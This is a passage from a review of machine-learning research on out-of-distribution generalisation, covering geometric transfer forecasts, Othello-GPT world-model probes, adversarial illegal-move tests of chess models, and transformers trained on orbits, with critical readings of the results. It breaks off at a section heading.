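The PyTorch software library offers some networks with two sets of weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights come from newer training recipes and always score higher on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues took 20 such architectures and estimated D and Ψ using 50 ImageNet pictures from each of two random classes, repeating this 100 times. If one set of weights was higher on both measures by more than the estimation error, they predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then fitted linear classifiers on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft, food and skin lesions.

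Each cell below gives v1 first and v2 second, with accuracies in per cent.

| Architecture | D | Ψ | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars | Aircraft | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y, 1.6GF | 11.06 / 8.60 | 0.933 / 0.909 | 78.0 / 80.9 | 87.5 / 79.5 | 53.9 / 40.6 | 42.8 / 25.9 | 8 of 9 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 9.19 / 10.59 | 0.914 / 0.925 | 78.5 / 81.6 | 81.1 / 82.3 | 42.3 / 47.5 | 27.6 / 28.0 | 8 of 9 |
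| ViT-H/14 | 9.89 / 8.32 | 0.946 / 0.907 | 85.7 / 88.6 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 85.5 / 88.9 | 46.9 / 55.2 | 1 of 9 |

ImageNet accuracy can be a very poor guide to accuracy on other datasets. The RegNet's v2 weights, for example, are almost three points better on ImageNet but 17 points worse on aircraft. Over the 14 pairs with scored forecasts, the geometric rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

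That second figure is a poor baseline, because reversing a rule that does worse than chance gives one that does better. In these 14 pairs, always choosing v1 would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The geometric rule chose v1 in 13 of the pairs, so its whole advantage of seven comparisons comes from the remaining pair, the Wide ResNet. The absence of a forecast for the other six pairs does seem informative. The 37% corresponds to 67 of 180 comparisons across all 20 pairs, which implies that v2 won about half the time where the rule made no forecast. The measures therefore probably carry some information beyond "older weights transfer better", but 14 pairs, eight of them RegNets, are not enough to establish how much.

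The forecasts were also more accurate for convolutional networks (right in 80 of 99 comparisons) than for vision transformers (12 of 27). Other measures and combinations scored between 62% and 76%, some slightly above D and Ψ together. Chou and colleagues accept this because they wanted to show that geometry is informative, not to find the best measure. When they fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars instead of freezing them, v1 sometimes learned faster at first, but both versions ended up with similar accuracy.

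### What a geometric forecast can be used for

The method's main advantage is that it needs no OOD data. Someone choosing between two downloaded networks can compute D and Ψ from the original training classes before knowing what the new task will be. But the forecast only ranks whole networks, so it cannot identify the inputs on which a network will fail, such as the cow on the beach. Chou and colleagues suggest that low D and Ψ reflect reliance on a small set of features, as in shortcut learning, but they do not test whether the networks with low values were using shortcuts.

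Low dimensionality and poor transfer may also share a common cause. A training recipe that pushes each class into a tight cluster could separately lower dimensionality and damage transfer, in which case raising the dimensionality would not help. Chou and colleagues leave such interventions to future work, but they cite a 2023 study in which Zhu and colleagues encouraged networks to learn more diverse and less correlated features and found that this improved OOD performance on images and video. That result is better evidence of a causal link than another correlation would be.

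By contrast, Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that networks with *lower* dimensionality in their last hidden layer had higher test accuracy, and Sheppard and colleagues cite work in which dimensionality drops sharply around the time a network begins to solve unseen arithmetic problems. Both findings concern new examples of a familiar task, where discarding irrelevant variation helps. New classes can make that variation relevant, which may explain why low dimensionality predicts worse performance on them. However, Galanti and colleagues showed in 2022 that the tight clustering of classes can carry over to new classes if a network has trained on enough classes with enough examples of each. Low dimensionality is therefore a warning sign only for a particular kind of shift and, perhaps, only when the range of training classes was limited.

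A study of mouse vision offers a partial parallel. *Generalizable Representation Geometry for Grating Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex* trained decoders on the brain's responses to striped patterns within a limited range of orientations and tested them on other orientations. Generalisation correlated with both the dimensionality and the curvature of the responses. A similar geometry appeared in PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of natural videos, so a generative objective may be one way to obtain it.

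Chou and colleagues call extending their method to language models an open challenge. They suggest first identifying the relevant kinds of failure and then looking for measures that correlate with them. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li et al., 2025), the closest work they cite, used attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict how language models would behave out of distribution. Attention patterns are closer to the mechanism than the dimensionality of a cloud of representations is, because they show which parts of the input the model draws on.

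## Board-game models and their internal boards

In a board game, a short program can compute the exact position after any list of moves, and every legal reply. Researchers can therefore check a model's internal representation of the board against the actual position, change that representation, and work out in advance what the model should do on the changed board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, the best-known test case.

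### A transformer trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter many squares.

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained only to predict the next move, so its objective is generative, like a language model's. Its input is a list of squares, such as D3 and C5, without the colours of the discs, the layout of the board or the rules. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-play version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorised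 games, they also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. On the random-play version, linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

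In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75.0% to 99.6% by changing the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour of a disc, with +1 for black, is then

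colour = m × s

A linear probe can add m and s but cannot multiply them, so if the network stores the two separately, a linear probe for colour can do no better than chance on occupied squares. About half the squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that classifies empty squares correctly and occupied ones at chance would score about 75%, as the colour probe did. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

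It is easier to compute whether a square is occupied than who owns the disc on it. A square is occupied if it appears in the list of moves, and a linear probe could already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads. Working out who owns a disc requires applying the rules for flipping. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with baselines that include who played each square and how long ago, but never flip a disc. It finds that the case for a world model is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

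### Changing the board inside the model

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. They then let the remaining layers run and compared the network's top N predictions with the N moves that would be legal on the altered board. The error count adds illegal moves among the predictions to legal moves missing from them. Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of edit with a single addition at each layer,

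x′ = x + α p

where x is the activation, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, gradient method | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc to give an unreachable board, gradient method | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc, addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |
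| Flip a disc after move 30, addition | 1.99 | 0.11 |

An error count of 0.12 corresponds to about one wrong move in every 17 cases, so the edits worked almost perfectly. The second row matters most for distribution shift because no legal game leads to those boards, and the later layers still applied the rules to them correctly. But each edit changes only one square and supplies the new board directly, so these results don't show whether the earlier layers compute the right board from an unfamiliar list of moves.

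### Rules for particular squares

Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network has more than one way to predict legal moves. From about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Towards the end of a game, most empty squares are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. The edits still worked after move 30, which suggests that the network combines the simpler rule with the board.

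The network is also least reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT assigned to illegal moves rose to 7.1% by move 58. They also tried to detect illegal moves in a game from the distance between the network's activations at successive moves. The AUC was about 0.68, or 0.75 with features from the best sparse autoencoder, and the distances for legal and illegal moves overlapped a lot.

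Othello-GPT seems to compute the board largely through many local rules, rather than by updating it after every move as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to update the board that way, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that follows one such rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not check whether A4 trapped those discs, so it can give the wrong answer when A4 was legal because of a column or a diagonal, and other parts of the network then have to correct it.

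Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree to predict its activation from the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, trees with at most four levels explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty square followed along a diagonal by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own.

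Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the effect on the move it makes legal. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do what their trees describe, but the move usually kept much of its probability when they were switched off. They conclude that other mechanisms contribute, and cite a study of circuits that carry changes of ownership forward through the game and do not follow such rules.

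This "bag of heuristics" is compatible with an internal board, although researchers sometimes present the two as alternatives. Some of the rules build the board, and others use it to find legal moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept both findings and conclude that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour. The heuristics do give less reason to expect the network to handle unfamiliar games. Unlike a single general procedure for flipping discs, which would work on every board, a collection of local rules may work only where training included enough examples to correct their mistakes.

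### The same board reached by different moves

If the board governs a model's behaviour, the model should predict the same continuations after any two games that reach the same board with the same player to move. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of the Othello results, a model trained on championship games failed. It predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board, and it produced mostly invalid games when a small fraction of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The model trained on random games did not fail in this way. The original probes had also been less accurate on the championship model, with a lowest error of 9.4%, compared with 1.7% on the random-play model.

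Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask a harder question: whether a model generalises by board when it learns something new. Their *inductive bias probe* works as follows:

1. Assign every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 positions with these labels.
3. Record its answers on other positions.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
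5. Compare the answers for pairs of positions.

R-IB, the inductive bias towards *respecting* state, is the share of comparisons in which two positions with the same board get the same answer. D-IB, the bias towards *distinguishing* state, is the share of comparisons in which two positions with different boards get different answers. Neither score measures whether the answers are correct.

Suppose positions A₁ and A₂ reach board A by different moves, while B₁ and B₂ reach board B. Four rounds of fine-tuning give these answers:

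| Round | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two same-board pairs give eight comparisons over the four rounds. The answers match in seven, so R-IB is 7/8, or 0.875. The four different-board pairs give 16 comparisons, and the answers match in ten, so D-IB is 1 − 10/16, or 0.375. An ideal learner would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, since random labels for two boards match half the time.

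Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In the example, random answers would give an R-IB of 0.5, and identical answers everywhere would give a D-IB of 0. With those values as the zero points, both rescaled scores are 0.75. Both scores are necessary because a model that answers at random gets a rescaled D-IB of about 1, and one that always gives the same answer gets an R-IB of 1.

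### Othello and the lattice

Vafa and colleagues tested transformers, RNNs, LSTMs and two Mamba models on Othello and on a *lattice*, a line of up to five positions along which a walker steps left or right or stays put. They compared networks pretrained to predict the next move with networks of the same design that began fine-tuning from random weights. Unlike the transformers, the other models carry an internal state forward from one move to the next.

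| Model (untrained / pretrained) | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello | R-IB, lattice | D-IB, lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 / 0.703 | 0.843 / 0.624 | 0.268 / 0.483 | 0.742 / 0.677 |
| RNN | 0.228 / 0.632 | 0.990 / 0.797 | 0.346 / 0.574 | 0.749 / 0.803 |
| LSTM | 0.438 / 0.563 | 0.681 / 0.610 | 0.456 / 0.782 | 0.718 / 0.921 |
| Mamba | 0.303 / 0.682 | 0.929 / 0.728 | 0.260 / 0.571 | 0.771 / 0.866 |
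| Mamba-2 | 0.468 / 0.653 | 0.896 / 0.694 | 0.244 / 0.617 | 0.785 / 0.864 |

The pretrained transformer's top prediction in Othello was legal 99.9% of the time, yet pretraining left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB by 0.22. Pretraining raised R-IB but lowered D-IB in the other four networks. On the lattice, which has only five states to tell apart, pretraining improved both scores for every network except the transformer, whose D-IB fell slightly. Lattice scores were high with two positions and dropped as the number of positions grew.

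Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group boards by their legal moves, so they split the pairs of different boards by whether their legal moves matched. In Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the rest. All five networks showed this gap in both settings. When the team fine-tuned Mamba models to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. This fits the training objective, because two boards with the same legal moves call for the same prediction.

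Similarity between the test boards may also explain the low D-IB. All the Othello test positions come from different orderings of the same ten opening moves, so many of the boards differ by only a few discs. A network that represented the board square by square would give similar answers to similar boards, which lowers D-IB because the labels are random. Pairs of boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike than other pairs, which could account for part of the gap. Similarity cannot explain the R-IB result, however, because two positions with the same board should get the same answer however the network generalises.

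The scores also depend on the number of labelled positions used for fine-tuning. With 10 positions instead of 100, the pretrained transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363. With 500, its R-IB was 0.578 and its D-IB was 0.853.

The pretrained transformer did better than the untrained one on more natural tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to report which colour has more discs, whether Black has more in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more along the edges. The pretrained transformer scored 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.6%, while the untrained one scored 75.4%, 85.5% and 96.7%. Pretraining therefore helped the transformer work with boards, even though R-IB did not rise and D-IB fell.

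Vafa and colleagues argue that their scores predict success on these tasks. They combine the scores into a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and report its correlations with accuracy as 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960, without signs. Correlations recalculated from the published scores are nearly the same size, and all three are negative. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, about 23, because its answers were close to random, and it has the lowest accuracy on the edge task. The correlations therefore do not support the claim that networks with a stronger bias towards the board transfer better.

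### Chess models under attack

A direct test of reliability is to look for legal games in which a model makes an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model *sound* if no such game exists. They trained 24 chess models, varying the training games and the objective, and had programs play White against them. The strongest attack picks the legal move for White after which the model assigns the highest probability to some illegal reply.

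None of the models was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. If errors were independent, these models would make an illegal move in roughly 1% to 16% of games with 70 replies. Against the strongest attack, a model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of games. A model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess looked much safer, with an illegal move in about 39% of games.

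Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model benefited from steering games towards familiar positions, because it had learned to play good moves as well as legal ones. They therefore began games with random legal moves before starting each attack. The table shows how often the Lichess model then made an illegal move.

| How White chooses moves | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
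|---|---|---|---|---|
| To provoke an illegal reply | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| To raise the board probe's error | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

The rules of chess are the same in every column, so the rise shows that the model's grasp of them depends on the kind of position. Many models also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence against an abstract internal board. The cause may be simpler, because models of this design learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for later places were untrained.

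The last row of the table shows an attack that uses positions that confuse the board probe. If a model used the board that the probe reads to choose its moves, these positions should produce illegal moves. The attack was less effective than random play. Even when it worked, a misread board was rarely the reason, since only 19.3% of the Lichess model's illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe reported. In most of the other cases, the probe's board correctly ruled out the move. For a model trained on only 500,000 random games, 38.6% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board, so mistakes about the board may matter more when training data are scarce.

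Balogh and Jelasity also compared how each activation would change to improve the probe's prediction with how it would change to improve the move prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular in all 24 models. They conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of the models.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The chess probes read the last layer, where a model may already have used the board to choose a move. The Othello edits began in the middle layers and continued through the later ones. A board can remain readable in the last layer after it has stopped affecting the output, as happened with the vision models that count objects. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) cites chess work in which editing decoded features did change the predicted moves. The chess attacks do establish that an accurate board in the last layer does not guarantee a legal move.

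### Whether the tests elicit what the model has learned

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues against drawing conclusions about internal models from behaviour alone, and that anyone who claims a model lacks a robust world model should either examine the model's internals or show that the behavioural test fully elicits what the model can do.

This is a good reply to the R-IB and D-IB results. Fine-tuning on 100 arbitrary labels is an odd way to draw out knowledge of a board, and the same transformer did well when the tasks were counting discs. Critics of the paper's orbital experiment add that fine-tuning can destroy what it is supposed to measure. But Vafa and colleagues fairly object that several descriptions of the state may be decodable from one network, and an ordinary probe does not show which one the network uses. Editing the internal board answers this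 objection for Othello-GPT, at least on the positions tested.

The reply is much weaker against the chess attacks. The models were trained to predict moves, so an illegal move is a failure regardless of what a probe can read from them. Unused knowledge of the board would still be useful if further training could connect it to the output, as refitting the last layer did for the bird classifiers. Balogh and Jelasity tried something related by training half of their models to output the board state as well as predict moves, but this made almost no difference to how easily an opponent could force an illegal move.

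## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

Physics also allows tests of whether a model has learned the rules behind its data, because the rules are exact and a simulation can supply the true state at every moment. Vafa and colleagues used planetary orbits as the main case in the study that also tested Othello. Two replies in 2026 attributed their negative result to different causes, one to the test and the other to the design of the network.

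The terms of the dispute come from the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that weakens with the square of the distance, which also applies to many other problems. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like Kepler's description, something like Newton's, or neither.

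### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences. Each sequence lists the positions of a star and its one to ten planets at intervals of either a week or six months. Coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. They divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide, so that the transformer predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word.

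The program that produced the data left out the planets' pull on one another and computed each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Newton's law implies the same paths, but the program never had to compute a force at each step.

The network predicted orbits in new solar systems very well. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats each planet's last position, and 100 steps ahead it was roughly 1,000 times smaller. The network's R² was above 0.9999, but this is weaker evidence, because planets move so little in one step that the baseline would have an R² of about 0.998, based on the study's error figures.

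### Comparing the network with an oracle

R-IB and D-IB, the inductive bias scores for Othello, are special cases for a finite set of states. A planet's state is continuous. It consists of six numbers: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. The general probe follows the same steps as for Othello, but the 100 labels in each round come from a random linear function of the state. For each pair of inputs, Vafa and colleagues then compute how well the fine-tuned copies' predictions for one input predict their predictions for the other. This quantity is the *extrapolative predictability*. In the orbital experiment it is

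I(x_i, x_j) = − average over the copies of (prediction for x_i − prediction for x_j)²

Vafa and colleagues compute the same quantity for an *oracle*, a simple model that takes the true state as input. Suppose the oracle's predictions for orbits A and B always differ by 0.1, and those for A and C by 2. The oracle's values are then −0.01 and −4. If the network's predictions differ by 1 for A and B and by 0.1 for A and C, its values are −1 and −0.01, so it generalises as though A resembled C. The transformer often behaved like this. It could make quite different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

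For orbits, the probe's score depends on how a model represents the state, although Vafa and colleagues regard the probe as insensitive to this. A function that is linear in position and velocity is not linear in the size, shape and orientation of an ellipse, so a network that represents orbits as ellipses could have complete information about the state and still get a poor score. Their view is correct for Othello, where two boards are either the same or different.

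### Five formulas for gravity

To test force predictions directly, the team then fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of our solar system, with 1% of the positions labelled with the true force vector. It predicted the forces at the remaining positions poorly, but an oracle that averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled states did well.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict only the size of the force, using 9,000 systems with one planet each. They then applied *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. The correct formula is m₁m₂/r², up to a constant, where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Five samples of predictions gave five other formulas:

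| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions found the correct law in all five samples, so the method can find the law when the predictions are accurate.

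Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but their procedure doesn't support this. The five samples, which they call galaxies, are random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The network may have failed to learn a law of gravity, but it did not switch between five laws. Getting a different formula from each draw suggests that no short formula fits the predictions well.

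The oracle also had an advantage because its input included the masses, while the transformer had to predict the force from positions alone. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no visible effect on the planet's path, because a planet in these simulations has at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and usually much less. Vafa and colleagues tried to compensate by adding two labelled points from each test system to the training data. More convincingly, they trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies then move visibly, and the ratio of their masses can be calculated from the relative sizes of their orbits. Symbolic regression on this network's predictions gave m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong. Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure.

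### A fixed probe on frozen activations

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning overwrites the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They instead freeze the network and fit a linear probe that predicts a physical quantity at the next time step from the network's current activations. The probe must use the same weights at every time step, because weights that changed over time could track the planet's motion, and the probe would then do part of the physics calculation itself.

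They support this design with an error bound. It assumes that the network predicts the next state by adding an update g(h) to the current state x, with g(0) = 0. The expected squared error of the best fixed probe for the change in s is then at most

C₁ ε + C₂ K² Var(x) + a term of order Δt⁴

Here ε is the network's prediction error, Δt is the time step, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. K measures how sharply the relation between s and x curves. For example, let s = x². A small step Δ changes s by about 2xΔ, but a fixed probe must multiply Δ by the same number everywhere. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average multiplier is 10, which is right at x = 5 and five times too large at x = 1. The relation between gravitational force and position also curves sharply, particularly near the star.

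Internò and colleagues infer from an upper bound that the probe fails when the network predicts badly. This does not follow, because the actual error may be far below the bound. The derivation also treats g as nearly linear, and a transformer that chooses among coordinate bins does not produce its output by adding an update. The bound helps to explain why a linear probe might work, but the case for the probe depends on the experiments.

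Internò and colleagues replicated the 109-million-parameter transformer and tested it on 50 OOD sets of orbits, which they define as sets with parameters outside the pretraining range, such as the mass of the star. The error below is the average percentage error in the predicted force.

| Method | Error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 65.2% | 0.45 |
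| Fixed linear probe, frozen network | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Small nonlinear probe, frozen network | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Separate linear probe for each time step, frozen network | 12.1% | 0.96 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 81.5% | 0.05 |

Force is clearly easier to read from the frozen network than from the raw input. But the correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence for Newton's law than it seems. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 10 units, 1/r and 1/r² have a correlation of 0.96, so 0.91 is not high enough to distinguish an inverse-square law from a simple inverse one. Symbolic regression on the probe's output produced a 0.1/r² term, but the best formula also has a leftover sine term. Another candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gives a force that grows with distance.

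The comparison should include an untrained copy of the transformer but doesn't, and a linear probe can also succeed on a wide random network. Internò and colleagues also chose which layer to probe, the network's tenth block, by its results on the 50 OOD sets, which favours the probe. In our solar system the probe worked for most planets, but its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its error for Uranus was about 70%. The fine-tuned network did far worse, with a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter, as though the Sun repelled the planet.

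### How much fine-tuning explains

Fine-tuning changed the network's representations. In the deeper blocks, a measure of their similarity to the old ones fell from near 1 to below 0.2. Internò and colleagues also found that, among the neurons whose weights had changed most, the best single neuron's correlation with the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass did not fall. They describe this as erasure, but a drop of 0.15 is a partial loss, and the information may have moved to other neurons or combinations of neurons.

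Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass is always 1. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, where every planet orbits the same Sun, but not the test that produced the five wrong formulas, because Vafa and colleagues drew those 9,000 systems from the same wide range of star masses as the pretraining data. The formula that Internò and colleagues present as the fine-tuned network's law is the first of those five.

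Their comparison also varies both the training data and whether the weights are frozen. They trained the probe on varied examples from the pretraining distribution but fine-tuned the network on the narrow data. Training both on the same labelled examples would show how much of the gap comes from changing the weights.

### Gas, a red supergiant and a supernova

Internò and colleagues also tested networks that predict the next state of a simulated fluid, such as the gas in a star. The quantity to recover was the fluid's total internal energy, in simulations with new physical parameters. The percentages are again average errors:

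| | Turbulent gas layer | Red supergiant | Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 58.5% | 88.2% | 142.1% |
| Fixed linear probe, frozen network | 36.9% | 18.2% | 140.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 32.5% | 23.4% | 65.0% |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 41.2% | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| Network's own next-step error | 0.20 | 0.02 | at least 0.30 |

The supernova test is the strongest part of their argument. All the networks predicted the supernova badly, and the frozen probe reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Fine-tuning the whole network cut the error to 18.3% and raised the correlation to 0.71. The network probably learned to estimate the energy from the labels during fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned result alone might suggest that it had learned the physics of supernovae from predicting them.

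Fine-tuning did about as well as the frozen probe for the other two fluids, and fine-tuning the model's last layer did slightly better for the gas layer. Fine-tuning therefore does not always destroy the information a probe can read, so the collapse in the orbital experiment needs a more specific explanation.

The recovered laws are also less surprising than they seem. In the gas layer, internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure, which is one of the network's inputs, and symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 1.48 times the pressure. The frozen probe used the same weights at every location and added up the results, while the probe on the raw input had a separate weight for each of 65,536 numbers. With shared weights, the raw-input probe could have multiplied the pressure by 1.5 directly.

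Accurate prediction did not reliably make energy decodable either. For the red supergiant, the probe's error was 95.1% on a network with a next-step error of 0.05, but 25.6% on a network with a next-step error of 0.09.

### Fitting ellipses or computing forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu, Sophia Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original transformer did not learn Newton's law and look for changes that would make a transformer learn it. They begin with the coordinate bins. A transformer starts with unrelated vectors for bins 3,500 and 3,501, and has to learn from the data that they are neighbours. The usual loss helps little, because it penalises a near miss as heavily as a distant one. With 7,000 bins, the learned vectors captured position poorly, and a linear probe recovered it with an R² of only about 0.86. Using fewer bins, or predicting coordinates as continuous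 numbers, avoids this problem.

Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when a network generates an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the star or flies away. They added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every size of training set. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when there was plenty of training data, as in the original experiment.

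Even then, the network did not learn forces. Liu and colleagues had to restrict how many past positions it could see. For small time steps, Newton's law gives the next position from the last two:

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} − GM Δt² r_t / |r_t|³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the star, M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. A network that sees only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long record, so it has to use a local rule such as this one. Linear probes on frozen activations gave these approximate R² values:

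| Positions the network can see | Force | Parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted future positions more accurately, because a long record averages out noise. In the original data, the gravity term in the formula is about 0.015 AU for a planet like the Earth and steps of one week, roughly the width of one bin, but rounding the two past positions can introduce an error of up to 1.5 bins.

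A context of two positions would also be too short for the original task, because the formula requires the star's mass and the time step, and a model can't infer either from two positions. Vafa and colleagues varied both, while Liu and colleagues used a single time step.

*From Kepler to Newton* concludes that learning the right model is impossible without such built-in assumptions. Its experiments cover only one task, so they do not justify so strong a claim. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu himself argues that several world models can fit the same limited data equally well. He suggests training on more varied tasks instead, including chaotic motion. This might favour Newton's laws, because ellipses do not fit chaotic motion.

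None of this contradicts the original result. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the study tested whether models have so far progressed from good predictions to world models, not whether they can.

### Whether force is decodable

The studies examine different networks. Internò and colleagues appear to have trained a new copy of the original, since they describe a replication with the same number of parameters and training sequences but different training details. Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on simplified data. Any disagreement between the replies could therefore reflect differences between the networks as well as differences in interpretation.

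Both replies find that force can be decoded roughly, but not precisely, from a transformer that sees a long history. Internò and colleagues take this as a sign that physical laws are already emerging, and call the two studies complementary. Liu and colleagues think it suggests that the network has learned something other than those laws.

The geometry of an ellipse favours the more cautious reading. If a is half the length of the ellipse, e its eccentricity (how elongated it is) and θ the planet's angle from its closest approach to the star, then

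1/r² = (1 + e cos θ)² / (a² (1 − e²)²)

The ellipse and the planet's place on it determine 1/r², so a probe may recover force approximately from a network that represents both, even if the network never computes a force. Conversely, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse once the star's mass is known, which would explain why a probe can also recover the ellipse fairly well from the Newtonian network.

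### Whether the network uses force to predict

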